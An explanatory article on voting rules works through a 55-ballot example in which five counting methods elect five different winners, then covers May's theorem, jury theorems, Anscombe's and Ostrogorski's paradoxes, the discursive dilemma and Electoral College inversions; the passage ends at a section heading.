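# Voting rules: how simple majority, district counts and ranked ballots give different winners

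## Ballots, rules and one election with five winners

A voting rule is a fixed procedure for turning many people's ballots into one result. Countries use voting rules to fill offices, committees use them to hire, juries use them to award prizes, and companies use them to train AI systems on the preferences of many people. When there are only two options, most people would count the votes and choose the option with more. With three or more, several procedures are defensible, and they can produce different winners from the same ballots. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures and of what they can and cannot achieve.

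### Profiles, rules and majorities

A *profile* is the full set of ballots cast, one preference per voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting rule as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible profile. The decision may be a single winner, a tied set of winners or a ranking of all the candidates. Because the rule covers every profile, it fixes in advance the result for any set of ballots. A committee that chooses how to count the ballots after seeing them has no voting rule in this sense.

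There are many such functions, even with three voters, two options and no abstentions. The voters can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles, and a rule can assign the first option, the second option or a tie to each profile, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the general formula, which is *l*ᵏ rules for *k* profiles with *l* possible decisions on each. Most of these rules are silly, so anyone who wants a particular one needs a reason for it. For example, one rule always elects the option with fewer votes, and another always copies the same person's vote.

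A *majority* is more than half the votes, while a *plurality*, often confused with it in everyday speech, is more votes than any rival has, which may be well under half. In the 1992 United States presidential election, Bill Clinton received about 44.9 million votes, George Bush 39.1 million and Ross Perot 19.7 million, so Clinton had a plurality and nobody had a majority. A *head-to-head comparison* produces majorities even when there are many candidates, because it counts how many voters prefer each of two candidates and ignores the rest. If voters have ranked everyone, the counters can make every such comparison from the same ballots.

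### Three choices behind every count

Designing a count means deciding what voters mark on the ballot, how to group and weight the voters, and how to combine the ballots. *Votes from Seats*, by Shugart and Taagepera, uses a similar list to describe the electoral systems of whole countries: the ballot structure, the districts and the number of seats in each, and the formula that turns votes into seats.

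A method of counting can use only the information that the ballot collects. Depending on the ballot, a voter may name one candidate, rank all of them, approve of as many as she likes, or give each a score. *Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) also describes a ballot on which each voter spreads 100 points over the candidates. Two people who rank A, B and C in the same order could split their points very differently, with one giving A nearly everything and the other dividing the points almost evenly. A ranked ballot would not record that difference.

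The officials may next count all the ballots together, or let each district decide first and then add up the districts' decisions. They may also let some votes count for more. With two options, they record each vote *v* as +1 or −1, multiply it by the voter's weight *w*, and add up the products *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ. The first option wins if the total is positive, and the second wins if it is negative. If the weights are equal and positive, this is ordinary majority rule.

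Districts and formulas together can give parties with similar support very different numbers of seats. Shugart and Taagepera compare the Green Party of Canada, which won 6.8 percent of the vote and no seats in 2008, with the German Greens, who won 6.7 percent of the vote and 47 of 669 seats in 1998.

The quarrel over voting rules began with how to combine the ballots. In *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, the French mathematician and naval officer Jean-Charles de Borda disputed the common view that the candidate with a plurality is always the one the electors want. His example, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has published in English, has 21 voters. Eight put A first, seven B and six C, so A wins on first choices, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. Borda had taken the idea to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. His printed memoir came out in 1784 but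 is dated 1781, a date Brian (2008) calls a fake. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published his own *Essay*, based on head-to-head majorities. He granted that Borda's remedy, a points system, was simple and avoided many of the problems of plurality, but in a passage the MAA also translates, he denied that it was completely immune to them. Both men had medieval forerunners, Ramon Llull for head-to-head voting and Nicolas Cusanus for points. According to Barnett's *The French Connection*, the two French works were then essentially forgotten until the twentieth century. Arrow founded the modern field in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) by asking which rules could meet a list of reasonable conditions at once, and proved that none could.

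### Fifty-five ballots

Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York, gives an example of an election in which 55 voters rank five candidates. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, but only six of those rankings occur here.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
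| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Everyone votes in one group and every ballot weighs the same, so only the way of combining the ballots changes from here on.

**Plurality** counts only first choices. A has 18, B 12, C 10, D 9 and E 6 (the last two rows together), so A wins with just under a third of the vote.

A **runoff** keeps the two candidates with the most first choices, here A and B, and compares them head to head. The 18 voters in the top row prefer A. The other 37 rank A last, so B wins 37 to 18.

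**Instant runoff** repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

E goes out first, with four of E's six ballots going to B and two to C. D goes out next, and all nine of D's ballots move to C. That lifts C over B, who now has the fewest and goes out. All 16 of B's ballots rank C above A, so C wins 37 to 18. The result differs from the ordinary runoff only because of the order of removal. C was third on first choices, so the runoff dropped C at once, before C could collect votes from E and D.

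The **Borda count** gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. With five candidates, the places from first to last get 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Candidate | 1st (4) | 2nd (3) | 3rd (2) | 4th (1) | 5th (0) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 72 |
| B | 12 | 14 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 101 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 107 |
| D | 9 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 136 |
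| E | 6 | 12 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 134 |

D wins by two points out of the 550 that the 55 voters hand out between them. A, the plurality winner, comes last.

**Head-to-head comparison** takes the candidates in pairs. Each cell in the next table shows the number of voters who rank the candidate on the left above the candidate at the top.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
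| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

E beats A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27. A candidate who wins all such contests is a *Condorcet winner*, and E is one. (Malkevitch's text prints the contest between D and E as 37 to 18 for E, a slip; the ballots give 28 to 27.)

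The row totals equal the Borda points because a ballot that ranks D above three others adds one to each of three cells in D's row and also gives D three points. The table therefore shows how the Borda count and head-to-head comparison differ. E wins four contests and D wins three, but D beats C by 43 to 12, a far wider margin than E's over C. The Borda count adds all 43 of those votes to D's total, while head-to-head comparison records only a win.

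Ranking the candidates by first choices gives the order A, B, C, D, E, and ranking them by head-to-head majorities gives exactly the reverse. E beats every other candidate, D beats everyone but E, C beats B and A, and B beats A. E has the fewest first choices, but no voter ranks E lower than third.

### How much one profile can prove

The same 55 ballots produce five different winners under five rules, which shows that the choice of rule can decide an election. This one set of ballots is enough to disprove any general claim that two of these rules always agree. Malkevitch points out that nobody could prove, for instance, that a runoff winner must also be the Borda winner. In his column for the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*, he uses the example to argue against treating an election result as simply a product of what the voters want. The University of Kentucky's classroom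 worksheet *We Have a Winner!* gives students the same ballots and asks them to find, for each candidate, a reasonable method that elects that candidate.

The five-winner result here depends on a narrow margin. If one of the 12 voters in the second row swapped E and D, D would beat E by 28 to 27 and win both the Borda count and every head-to-head contest, leaving four different winners instead of five. *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives a profile of 100 voters in which plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and head-to-head comparison elect four different candidates, and a runoff of the top two on those ballots would elect the fifth. There too the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are almost level, at 51 votes to 49 head to head and 247 points to 244. Constructed examples don't show how often real voters produce such a profile. Evidence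 on that has to come from ballots people actually cast, such as those in the 421 American ranked-choice elections that Fox and Bruyns (2025) examined in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*.

The example also assumes that voters would submit the same rankings under every rule and that the same five candidates would stand, but either assumption could fail. The ten voters who favour C rank B second and A last. If they knew that plurality was in force and had seen a poll, they could vote for B, who would then beat A by 22 to 18. B would also win under plurality if C withdrew, according to a University of Wisconsin teaching sheet on these ballots. C's withdrawal would change the Borda winner from D to E as well, because D would lose the 43 points it gets from being ranked above C, while E would lose only 36. Real voters who knew the rule might therefore never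 cast these 55 ballots. The comparison isolates the effect of the count by holding the rankings and the candidates fixed, though both tend to change with the rule.

The rules are not all equally good just because every candidate wins under some rule. A is the last choice of 37 of the 55 voters and loses every head-to-head contest by 37 to 18. Plurality elects A only because it ignores everything below each voter's first choice. This was Borda's complaint, and it is a reason to think worse of plurality. The choice between D and E is harder. A majority prefers E to each of the other candidates, but E beats D by only one vote, and D's total support across all the head-to-head contests is slightly larger than E's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who prefer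 the Borda winner, and describes the debate as unsettled.

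## Simple majority on one question and on several

If there were two candidates instead of five, the rules that picked different winners from Malkevitch's 55 ballots would all elect the candidate with more votes. The American mathematician Kenneth May showed that majority rule is the only rule that meets a few modest conditions. This gives it unusually strong support for deciding a single yes/no question, though it ignores how much each voter cares. It has a different problem when the same voters answer several questions.

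### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules for choosing between two options, here X and Y. Besides giving a result for every profile, which may be a tie, the rule must meet three conditions:

- *Anonymity*: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, and a tie remains a tie.
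- *Positive responsiveness*: if X is winning or tied, and some voters move towards X while nobody moves away, then X wins. A single changed vote is enough to break a tie.

Majority rule meets all of these conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. He allowed voters to be indifferent (Hansen 2009), and the proof is shortest if indifferent voters count as abstaining.

1. By anonymity, it makes no difference who cast which vote. The result can depend only on how many people voted for X, how many voted for Y and how many abstained.
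2. Suppose X and Y have equal numbers of votes, and let every voter switch sides. The totals are the same as before, so the result must be the same. By neutrality it must also be the opposite. Only a tie is its own opposite, so equal votes give a tie.
3. Suppose X has *m* more votes than Y. Let *m* of X's supporters abstain, which produces a tie by step 2. Now restore their votes one at a time. The first breaks the tie in X's favour, and X stays ahead as the others return. X therefore wins whenever it has more votes, and by neutrality so does Y.

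Any rule other than simple majority violates at least one of the conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples. Dictatorship and unequal voting weights violate anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote for change violates neutrality, because the status quo wins by default. Requiring two thirds for either option to win violates positive responsiveness, because one changed vote will not usually end a deadlock.

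The theorem is about procedure and does not show that the majority will choose well. It also applies only to choices between two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The section on head-to-head contests discusses this problem.

### Majorities as judges of fact

Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. In his *Essay* of 1785, Condorcet argued that majorities tend to answer such questions correctly. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

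If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. The probability that the majority is right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The calculation for larger groups is the same but has more terms.

| Chance that the majority is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
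| Each right with probability 0.6, independently | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Each right with probability 0.4, independently | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| Each right with probability 0.6, but with evidence that misleads everyone a quarter of the time | 60% | 71% | 75% |

Independent votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. As the number of tosses grows, the share of heads tends to get closer to the coin's probability of landing heads. If each voter is more often wrong than right, adding enough voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong, as the middle row shows.

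Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Voters who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room among the common causes that lead people to err together. In the bottom row of the table, the evidence is sound three times out of four, and each voter has a 0.7 chance of being right when it is. When the evidence misleads, that chance falls to 0.3. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but the majority's chance of being right cannot exceed 75 percent, however many people vote, because a large group will almost always be wrong when the evidence misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem that allows for such cases. Under its assumptions, adding voters still helps, but even very large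 groups remain fallible.

Adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right only if the newcomers are about as competent as the existing members. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, because the group is right only 74.4 percent of the time. This seems to support rule by experts, but the philosopher David Estlund objects that, although some people are more competent than others, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could reasonably object to being ruled by those chosen.

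The jury theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer before the vote. A presidential election may not have one because the question is vague. Voters might be judging who would best promote the public good, or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Questions of taste may have no correct answer either.

### The chance of being on the winning side

Another defence of majority rule does not assume that questions have correct answers. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae considered a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing what questions will come up, and who wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the best choice for such a person. The usual statement of the Rae–Taylor theorem assumes that each voter is equally likely to favour either option and that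 a win is worth the same to everyone.

Three voters facing a yes-or-no question can produce eight combinations of votes, or profiles, which the textbook chapter *The Majority Rule* treats as equally likely. Under majority rule, all three voters win in the two unanimous profiles and two voters win in each of the other six. Each voter therefore wins 75 percent of the time, since there are 18 wins out of a possible 24. If change required unanimity, there would be 15 wins, or 62.5 percent. Under a dictator, one voter always wins and the other two win half the time, for an average of 67 percent. No rule can produce more wins than majority rule, because it puts the larger group on the winning side in every profile.

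The advantage shrinks as the electorate grows. A voter's chance of winning is one half plus half the probability that the other voters split evenly, because her vote decides the result only when they do. With 100 other voters, the probability of an even split is about 8 percent, so her chance of winning is about 54 percent.

### Intensity and permanent minorities

Suppose 51 people would each gain one unit of benefit from a new road and 49 would each lose ten. The road wins by 51 to 49, although the total loss exceeds the total gain by 439 units. The tally would be the same if the 51 cared intensely and the 49 hardly at all. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* uses as its benchmark a planner who considers both the size of each side and the average strength of its preferences. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey similarly showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, total benefit is highest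 if each person's voting weight is proportional to what she stands to gain or lose. Rae and Taylor's result is the special case in which all stakes are equal.

A voting authority would have to learn how much voters care from the voters themselves, who could exaggerate. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) examined rules that treat voters alike and never reward anyone for misreporting, whatever the others do. They proved that the outcome under any such rule can depend only on how many people are on each side, not on how strongly they feel. Simple majority is still the best of these rules in many settings, including those where one voter's strong preference makes it more likely that others feel strongly the same way. It can fail to be the best when members of the minority tend to care more than members of the majority. The better rule is then to toss a coin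 unless one side has a large enough lead. If two voters gain one unit each from a proposal and the third loses three, a coin toss halves the expected loss. Letting the lone voter win would remove the loss, but people could then help their own side by voting against it.

Charging for influence is another way to discourage exaggeration. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) models a market in which people trade votes before a majority decision. In equilibrium, only the most intense voter on each side wants to buy votes, and each seeks enough to control the outcome alone. This gives the minority a systematic advantage, so the market replaces one distortion with another. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) mentions two schemes that don't use money. Storable votes let people save a vote for a later question,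 and quadratic voting gives everyone a stock of credits to buy votes on the questions that matter most to them.

Storable votes would also help a group that keeps losing. Rae's chooser assumed she was equally likely to be on either side, but in a divided country she may know her side in advance. If the same 60 percent vote together on every question, the other 40 percent never win. Each vote still satisfies May's conditions, because anonymity applies within a single vote, regardless of who lost earlier ones.

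### Supermajorities, rights and the status quo

A two-thirds requirement would let that 40 percent block proposals, but not pass its own. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) collects the main justifications for such rules. Libertarians hold that nobody should have to obey authority or pay taxes without consenting, and since unanimous consent is impractical, they ask for the closest workable approximation. Juries must be unanimous or nearly so to convict because defendants are presumed innocent. Three quarters of the states must agree to amend the United States Constitution, on the argument that every state had to consent to join and so ideally every state should consent to new terms.

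Rights take some decisions away from majorities of any size. The economist Amartya Sen argued that each person should have a private sphere in which her own preference settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing which side to sleep on.

The standard objection to these protections is that they favour the status quo. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 voters in 100 can keep a law that the other 66 want to repeal, even if the law itself never won two thirds. A constitutional right that only a supermajority can amend has the same effect, whether it protects free speech or an owner's claim to slaves. Sen's private sphere is less open to this objection, because each person is free to choose either way and no collective default applies.

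Goodin and List consider a supermajority rule without the bias, in which both options need the same supermajority and neither wins by default, but this rule often produces deadlock. They proved that no rule can combine a veto for minorities, the same standard for both options, and a decision whenever one side has more votes. Simple majority lacks the veto, the ordinary supermajority rule sets different standards for the two options, and the symmetrical version doesn't guarantee a decision. For questions that must be decided, they suggest letting judges extrapolate from existing decisions or leaving the matter to the members of a federation.

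The choice therefore depends on whether there is a good reason to favour the default. In a criminal trial there is, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. There is no such reason to favour an existing tax rate or road, so people who want to keep it have to argue for it on its merits. A federation may not have a single status quo to protect, because each member can start from a different law.

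### Several questions at once

Five voters now decide three proposals, one at a time, by simple majority.

| Voter | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

All three proposals pass, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of them, so most voters are outvoted on most of the questions. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976. Plus Magazine illustrates it with five people voting on decorating the house, tidying the garden and buying a television.

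The paradox depends on how the No votes are spread. Only six of the 15 votes are No, but three voters cast two each, just enough for each of them to disagree with the result on two of the three questions. Voters 4 and 5 cast six of the nine Yes votes and agree with the result on every question.

Now suppose one party promises to pass all three proposals and another promises to reject all three. If each voter backs the party she agrees with on more proposals, voters 1, 2 and 3 choose the all-no party, which wins by 3 to 2. Yet on each proposal, a majority of voters disagrees with the winning party. Rae and his fellow political scientist Hans Daudt first presented this result in 1976, according to a 1989 column by Kelly. They called it the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had written at length about the harm of mixing many issues in one contest. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes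 in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a general form that covers every case where voting by party and voting issue by issue lead to different outcomes. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) applies the same table to a government with three seats. One party wins all three if people vote seat by seat, but its rival wins if they must choose a single party for the whole government.

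Both paradoxes assume that every question matters equally to every voter. If voter 1 cares more about proposal 1 than about the other two together, she is content with the result and would back the all-yes party, which would then win by 3 to 2. So the table alone does not show that three people have a serious grievance, but it does show that separate votes can produce a package that most voters would reject as a whole. The same can happen when people vote on an AI system's principles one at a time.

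The mathematician Carl Wagner showed that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters across the questions. In the paradox, more than half the voters agree with the outcome on fewer than half the questions. If nobody abstains, the average majority must then be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, even if everyone else agrees with the whole outcome. In the example it is 60 percent. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a proof that the paradox also cannot occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41 percent of the questions.

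When it does arise, a compromise is available. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that there is always a package that matches the separate majority votes on more than half the questions and has at least as many supporters as opponents. A supporter is someone who agrees with more than half of the package. Here the group could pass proposals 1 and 2 and drop proposal 3. Everyone except voter 3 agrees with two of these three decisions, so this package wins by 4 to 1, while the package of all three proposals fails by 3 to 2.

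The compromise is not stable, because a majority of 3 to 2 would still vote to put proposal 3 back. Baharav and colleagues prove more generally that if all voters share the same set of weights for the questions, any package that no other package can beat must follow the majority on every question. In the example, that package loses to its opposite, so every package loses to some other. The compromise can also fail when voters' weights differ. Even with only two different sets of weights, there are cases in which every package that survives a vote is very far from the majority's choices on the individual questions.

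### When the answers are logically linked

Any combination of those three proposals could have passed. A court can't combine its answers so freely, because some of them determine others. In an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if he had a duty not to do a certain thing and did it.

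| | Was there a duty? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict the law. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the problem can arise without any legal doctrine and called it the *discursive dilemma*. For example, most members of a panel of climate experts could agree that emissions will pass a certain level, and most could agree that if emissions pass that level, the temperature will rise by a certain amount, yet most could deny that it will rise that much.

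Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can meet four conditions when a group judges two independent propositions and their conjunction. The rule must work for any consistent set of individual opinions, give complete and consistent answers, and treat all members alike. It must also apply the same test to every proposition, looking only at who accepts that proposition, a condition they called *systematicity*. Majority voting fails because its answers can be inconsistent, and any other method of counting must also fail at least one of the conditions.

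The table above is enough to prove this for three judges. If the rule treats all judges alike and applies the same test to every proposition, whether the court accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Suppose two judges are enough. Then the court accepts the duty, the act and the statement that he is not liable, since each has two supporters, which is a contradiction. Suppose two are not enough. Then the court cannot accept that there was a duty, so to give a complete answer it must accept that there was none, a statement with only one supporter. But "he is liable" also has one supporter, so the court must accept that too, and it finds him liable for breaching a duty he did not have.

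A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the four properties. It could require more than two thirds of the votes for every statement, which keeps its answers consistent but can leave questions undecided. In the example, the three judges would have to be unanimous, and the court would decide nothing. The group could also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers settle later ones, but then whoever sets the order may determine the verdict. Voting only on the premises gives a complete and consistent answer here, but it gives up systematicity and gives the judges a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 3 believes that the defendant is not liable, yet her honest votes help to produce the opposite verdict. If she voted that there was no duty, that premise would lose its majority and the court would find the defendant not liable.

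## How a district count can reverse the popular vote

The court in the last example could reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether it voted on the whole case or on its parts. Dividing voters into groups can also reverse a result. In a *district count*, each group of voters decides first, and officials then add up the groups' decisions. If this makes the option with fewer votes overall win, the result is an *inversion*, which can happen even with only two options.

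### The smallest winning share

Suppose 25 people vote in five districts of five, and the candidate who wins the most districts wins the election.

| District | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Votes for Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

X wins by three districts to two with 36 percent of the vote. Y gets ten votes in the last two districts but needed only six to win both. Y would have won the election if the four extra votes had been cast in the other three districts.

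Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, gives the general limit. Take *k* districts with *n* voters each, both odd numbers so that nobody ties. The winner needs at least (*k* + 1)/2 districts and at least (*n* + 1)/2 votes in each of them. Multiplying these and dividing by the total number of voters, *kn*, gives the smallest winning share:

¼ × (1 + 1/*k*) × (1 + 1/*n*)

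With three districts of three voters each, a candidate can win a majority of districts with four of the nine votes, or 44 percent. With 101 districts of 1,001 voters each, 25.3 percent is enough. As the number of districts and the number of voters in each grow, the minimum share approaches one quarter, because the winner needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts. This limit assumes two candidates and equal districts in which everyone votes. It is lower if there are more candidates, or if the winner's districts count for more than their share of the votes.

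The American election of 1860 came close to this extreme. Abraham Lincoln won with about 40 percent of the vote against three opponents, and Miller found that he would also have beaten a united opposition. Giving all his opponents' votes to a single candidate, along with every elector from New Jersey, shifted only 11 electoral votes. Lincoln had carried most of the free states with no more than about 60 percent of the vote in each, while his opponents took the slave states with almost every vote cast there.

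### Fifty-five ballots in five districts

Malkevitch's 55 ballots produced a different winner under each of five rules when all the voters were in one group. District lines can also change the winner under a single rule, for example when the 55 voters are split into five districts of 11 and only first choices count.

| District | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | E |
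| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | E |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | C |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 | |

E wins two districts with six of the 55 first choices, while A, B and C win one each. A has three times as many first choices as E, but 11 of them are in one district, which A could have won with far fewer.

E cannot win more than two districts. With 11 voters and five candidates in each district, winning one takes at least three votes, and E has only six in total. E therefore could not win if the rules required a majority of the five districts, but each of the other four candidates can win three.

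| Elected | First choices in the three districts won | The other 22 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A | A6 B2 C1 D1 E1 in each | C7 B6 D6 E3 |
| B | B4 A3 C2 D2 in each | A9 E6 C4 D3 |
| C | C3 A2 B2 D2 E2 in two, C4 A3 B3 D1 in one | A11 B5 D4 E2 |
| D | D3 A2 B2 C2 E2 in each | A12 B6 C4 |

D wins a majority of the districts with 16 percent of the first choices, even though all the districts are the same size and no ballots have changed. Whoever draws the district lines could therefore choose the winner, so the next section covers deliberate line-drawing. Districts that count whole rankings instead of first choices raise a further problem, which is best discussed with the theorems on what no voting rule can do.

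### Inversions when people vote at random

A map designed to elect E shows only that an inversion is possible. One way to estimate how often inversions would happen by accident is to assign votes at random. Kenneth May did this in 1948, four years before he published his theorem on majority rule, and Miller believes it was the first theoretical work on inversions. May assumed that a candidate's share of the vote in each district was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of the other districts.

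Suppose a candidate wins two of three equal districts, beating 50 percent by *x* in one and by *y* in the other, and falls short of 50 percent by *z* in the third. She loses the popular vote if *x* + *y* is less than *z*. For any given *z*, the pairs of *x* and *y* that satisfy this form a triangle with an area of *z*²/2. Adding up these areas for every *z* between 0 and ½ gives a probability of 1/48. Such an inversion can happen in six ways, since either candidate can win two districts and any of the three can be the one that candidate loses. The probability of an inversion is therefore 6/48, or one in eight.

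Feix, Lepelley and colleagues extended the calculation to more districts in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (2002). When there were too many districts for an exact solution, they simulated a million elections for each number of districts. They also tried a second assumption, that each voter decides by tossing a coin.

| Chance of an inversion | 3 districts | 5 districts | Many districts (odd number) |
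|---|---|---|---|
| Every level of support in a district is equally likely | 12.5% | 14.3% | about 16.5% |
| Every voter tosses a coin | 16.2% | 18.1% | about 20.5% |

Neither assumption is realistic. Under the first, many districts vote almost unanimously, and under the second, all large districts split almost evenly. It is reassuring that such different assumptions give similar answers, but both treat neither candidate as the favourite. When Feix and colleagues gave one candidate an advantage, the risk fell quickly. With 51 districts, and the favourite's support in each equally likely to be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent, inversions happened about 7 percent of the time. Raising both ends of that range by one point cut the figure to about 1.5 percent. The risk depended on the size of her average lead relative to the differences between districts.

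### American presidential elections

Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, which has 538 electors. Each state has as many electors as members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all of its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. In *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019) count four inversions, elections in which the winner of the popular vote lost the presidency, between 1836 and 2016. They occurred in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. None occurred for more than a century before 2000, and then two occurred in five elections. The three economists wanted to know which of these periods was unusual.

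Presidential elections come only 25 times a century, so the record alone could not settle the question. They used the results in each state to estimate how much elections vary, and then simulated new ones. Their basic model treats the vote share *V* of one party in state *s* in election *t* as a sum:

*V*ₛₜ = *α*ₛ + *γ*ₜ + *φ*ₛₜ + *X*ₛ*δ*ₜ

Here *α* is the party's usual support in that state, *γ* is a swing that affects the whole country, and *φ* is a swing in that state alone. The last term is a swing shared by states with similar characteristics, such as their region or the education of their voters. The economists drew random swings, worked out who won each state, and added up the popular votes and the electors. They repeated this 100,000 times for each model. They estimated each period separately because parties and their regional strengths have changed so much.

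| Period | Chance of an inversion if the popular vote is within one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1836–1852 | 39% |
| 1872–1888 | 44% |
| 1916–1932 | 40% |
| 1936–1956 | 43% |
| 1988–2016 | 42% |

The results for the two middle periods are less certain, because landslides provide little information about close elections. The similarity between periods is still surprising, given that the country grew from 24 states to 50 and gave the vote to women and Black Americans over these years.

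The main modern estimate rests on only eight elections, which is an obvious weakness. To address this, Geruso and colleagues ran 109 versions of the modern model. Some left out the elections that were inversions, and some gave all third-party votes to one side. Others assumed no formula for the swings and instead gave each state its result from a randomly chosen past election. The lowest estimate was 40 percent and the median was 43 percent. In a separate test, they moved large states or swing states up to ten points towards either party. This greatly changed which party was likely to win, but the chance of an inversion in a close election stayed at about 40 percent or more.

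These figures are about twice as high as those for random votes, mainly because they cover only elections within one point. At an exact tie, the popular vote does not help predict the winner. Miller reached a similar result more simply, by shifting every state's vote in each past election by the same amount until the result changed. He put the chance of an inversion at about one half when the popular vote is almost tied and about one quarter when the lead is one point, an average of a little over a third. The historical record is consistent with both estimates but too short to test them. Only six of the 46 elections from 1836 to 2016 were within one point, and two of those, 1888 and 2000, were inversions.

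A candidate can also lose with a larger lead. Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 despite winning the popular vote by 2.1 points, and Geruso and colleagues estimate that a modern Democrat who leads by three points still has a 15 percent chance of losing. In the next two elections, the winner of the popular vote also won the presidency. Donald Trump led by about 1.5 points in 2024 and won by 312 electoral votes to 226. Joe Biden led by about 4.5 points, or seven million votes, in 2020 and won by 306 to 232. But his combined lead in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin was only about 43,000 votes, and losing all three states would have left him tied at 269.

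The journal article, Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2022), puts the less popular candidate's chance of winning a close race at about 40 percent. The first version of the study gave 45 percent, and that figure still circulates because UT Austin News reported it in *In a Close Race, the Less Popular Candidate Has a 45% Chance*.

### Four causes of American inversions

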